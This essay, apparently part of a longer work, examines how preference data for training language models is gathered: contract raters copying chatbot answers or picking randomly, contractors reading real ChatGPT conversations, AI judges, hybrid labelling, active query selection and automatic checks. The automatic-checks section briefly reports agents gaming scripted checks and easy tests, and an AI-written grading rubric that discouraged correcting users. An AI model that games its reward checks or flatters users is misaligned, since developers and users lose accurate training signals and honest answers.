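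Journalists now regularly do this work. Nieman Lab's *Meet the journalists training AI models for Meta and OpenAI* (2025) describes how the gig platform Outlier recruited them, including a recent journalism graduate who had never heard of the company. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* (2026) describes one journalist who reviewed AI-generated videos for the financial stability and another who joined the AI company xAI after months of looking for work. Journalists who need the income know how to check facts, which is useful in a rater, but they can't easily object to deadlines that leave no time for checking.

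### Raters who hand the job to an AI

Short deadlines and dull work give raters a reason to ask a chatbot for the answer. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a report for the technology site 404 Media, Joseph Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors who worked on OpenAI's models. The projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said it happened all the time. A contractor who admitted using AI said they had felt no joy in the job, and shared what appeared to be a termination letter that mentioned the "authenticity" of their work.

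Other contractors check raters' work for signs of AI use. Under their instructions, these reviewers may not use AI detection tools, because the tools are unreliable, and must judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. Signs include repeated words, typical AI punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell raters which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide.

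Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used them.

These checks work best on written critiques. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better, waits a few minutes and clicks on its choice leaves no odd wording to detect. Checking whether raters agree may make things worse, because two people who consult the same chatbot will usually agree and so look more reliable than two honest people who read the replies and disagreed.

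Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or deliberately picked the worst reply. They weren't sure it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating. The effect may indeed be small. Suppose honest raters pick the better reply 75% of the time. If a tenth of raters choose at random, the share of correct choices falls to 72.5%. If that tenth deliberately picks whichever reply looks worse, it falls to 70%. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, more data kept helping even when noise reversed a third of the labels.

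Copied AI judgements are more worrying because their errors aren't random. If the chatbot rates long answers too highly, every rater who copies it adds to the same bias. The developer also pays human wages for AI feedback, without knowing which judgements came from people. Nobody has published how many raters copy, and the evidence so far consists of a few anonymous accounts and some internal documents.

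### People reading private chats

Developers want raters to judge real requests, because invented ones differ from what users ask for. Using real requests means showing users' conversations to strangers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported on 14 September that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors read a user's request, summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and critique several replies. The aims include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and stopping it from presenting itself as human.

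Contractors don't see usernames, but a summary of the user's "memories" sometimes appears above the request. It can include earlier uses of the chatbot and where the person may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share what they wrote, so they presumably didn't expect a person to read it.

OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model designed to detect and remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledges in its description of the model that it can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. The contractors' guide includes an instruction to report any personal information they come across, but they can do so only after reading it.

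Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that OpenAI didn't answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review, and said that this applies to users who have switched on the relevant setting and that it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini app carries a notice that people review some saved chats.

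Two ChatGPT users then filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy and let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. No court has yet tested these claims. A public radio segment, WKNO's *OpenAI's effort to use human reviewers to evaluate ChatGPT raises privacy questions* (2026), covered the subject in November.

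In Europe, the argument may depend on what OpenAI told users when it collected their conversations. Constantin points to a September 2025 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must inform people before it passes their data on. The court assessed this duty from the company's point of view, so it applies even if the recipient can't identify anyone. On that reading, OpenAI would have to tell users about the sharing even if it removed their usernames. But the judgment concerned a different case, and the article doesn't report any ruling on Project Lily.

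Better filtering would reduce the privacy problem but not remove it. A rater who knows that a user is a nurse in a small town can judge a reply to a question about work far better than one who sees only the question. But those details could also identify the nurse, so deleting them protects the user and leaves the rater less informed. Developers could ask users for permission to keep the details, but the users who agree may not be typical, and they would probably withhold their most sensitive conversations first.

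### AI judges

The cheapest way to replace a rater is to ask a language model which reply is better. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. They trained one summarising model on human preferences and another on an AI's. People preferred the human-labelled model to an imitation-trained one 73% of the time, and the AI-labelled model 71% of the time. Compared directly, the two were preferred equally often. On harmlessness, training with AI labels did better, with 88% of replies harmless compared with 76% for human labels.

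Those were single replies, the easiest case. Both Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues tested AI judges on longer interactions and found that they were often wrong. CollabLLM's results with real users suggest that training can still work with an imperfect judge, although its reward didn't depend on the AI judge alone.

A developer can try to make up for a weaker judge by taking the majority of several votes from it. Suppose a person picks the better reply 75% of the time, and an AI judge does so 65% of the time at a tenth of the price per vote. If the AI's errors were independent, a majority of five votes would be right 76% of the time and cost half as much as one person's vote. But a model asked five times mostly repeats the same mistakes. Using different models helps only as far as their mistakes differ, and models trained on similar text and preferences may share many of them.

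People still have to decide what the AI judge should look for and check its choices, and both jobs are easy to underestimate. For instance, when Bhattacharjee and colleagues had an AI write grading instructions, the instructions discouraged correcting the user, which the researchers hadn't asked for. The judge has usually learned from human preferences, so some of the human labour has only moved to an earlier stage. This happened to the work of GlobalLogic's raters, if they really were training their automatic replacement.

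### Sending only the hard cases to people

Most comparisons are easy, so paying people to label them all is wasteful. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) first had a language model label every comparison. They fitted a reward model to those labels, used its scores to find examples the language model had probably got wrong, and had people correct them. On two standard datasets, this matched training on full human labels with 6 to 7% of the human effort.

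In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied which examples gain most from a human label. They collected both human and AI labels for 10,000 comparisons and trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform if trained on a given mixture of the two. The mixtures they selected produced better reward models than human or AI labels alone. Requests with moderate safety concerns or complicated aims gained most from human judgement, so human labels did more here than provide a second opinion on close calls.

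Such systems can miss mistakes in cases that look easy. An AI judge may give a confidently stated false claim a high score without signalling any uncertainty, so the example never reaches a person. It helps to have people check a random sample of the supposedly easy cases. If they check 300 and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate among them is below 1%. This assumes that people would notice the errors, which the raters in the study by Wen and colleagues often didn't.

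The people who remain no longer get the easy and harmless cases, so each judgement takes longer and more of the material is upsetting. Sawyer's job changed in much this way when occasional exposure to extreme content became full-time. Cutting human effort by 94% won't cut costs by 94% if the remaining work needs experts, more time or proper psychological support.

### Choosing what to ask

Active selection still uses human judges but asks them the questions expected to improve the reward model most. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on the same data, generated many pairs of clips, and asked people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most.

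When a single model predicts 50% for a pair, it may not have learned enough about such pairs, or it may have learned that people are evenly split. Another human judgement helps a lot in the first case and very little in the second, so the 50% prediction alone isn't enough reason to choose the pair. Comparing two models' predictions shows the difference. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, they have learned different things from the data, and a human answer will correct at least one of them. If both predict 50%, people may simply disagree.

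Selecting which comparisons to show human judges has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues found that their selection method, which they called a crude approximation, did worse in some tasks than choosing pairs at random. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used a more refined measure of uncertainty and reached high performance with far fewer queries. However, that experiment used a model in place of human judges. People get tired and misread questions, and they would probably be less consistent on the awkward comparisons that such a method selects.

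Choosing carefully what to show people can also help them judge better, as it did in the grid game that Solomon and colleagues used. Their program needed the game's scoring rule to find the most revealing board. A household robot's developer has no such rule, but could look for episodes where two versions of the agent behave very differently.

Under this approach, people still provide every label, but the developer needs fewer of them. Because the selected questions are unusual by design, the developer needs a separate random sample to measure how often the agent pleases people in ordinary use.

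### Checking results automatically

Some preference data can be produced without a person or a model judging the replies. In mathematics, a program can check which reply has the correct answer and mark it as preferred. Lambert describes another method for requests that include a rule a program can check, such as a request for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The developer asks a model for the poem twice, once with the rule and once without it. Both poems go into the training data as replies to the full request, with the first marked as preferred and the second as rejected.

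Making each comparison this way takes a few seconds of computation. A program can then check that the preferred poem follows the rule and the rejected one breaks it, because a model may ignore an instruction or satisfy it by accident. Lambert reports that preference data made in such ways has meaningfully improved models' ability to follow instructions and do mathematics.

An automatic check measures some properties of an agent's output exactly and ignores the others. For example, a poem can pass a check that every sentence starts with "g" and still be dreadful. DeepMind's agents trained on scripted checks and the programming model that Wen and colleagues trained on easy tests both had this problem. People have to choose the checks, look for ways an agent could cheat them and judge everything the checks leave out. For an interactive agent, that includes whether it understood the request.

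### How much human preference data leading models use in 2026

Lambert says that the exact balance between human and AI judgements in the preference data behind the latest models is not publicly known, and that by 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many smaller teams collect no human preferences and rely on AI feedback or existing reward models instead. Apart from preferences, developers now pay people mainly to write training prompts and to set tasks at the limit of what models can do.

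The largest developers still use human feedback. Cox's reporting shows contractors rating ChatGPT's replies in September 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that human review helps improve its models. But we can't tell from the number of raters how much their ratings affect training. A thousand people might label most of the data, or they might mainly check AI judges that label far more.

OpenAI's instructions to contractors indicate what developers still want from people. Contractors judge whether a reply fits the user's intent and whether its style is clear, natural and "appropriately warm". A program can't check these qualities, and an AI judge's ratings of them need to be tested against human judgments. Automatic checks can do more of the evaluation in mathematics and much of programming.
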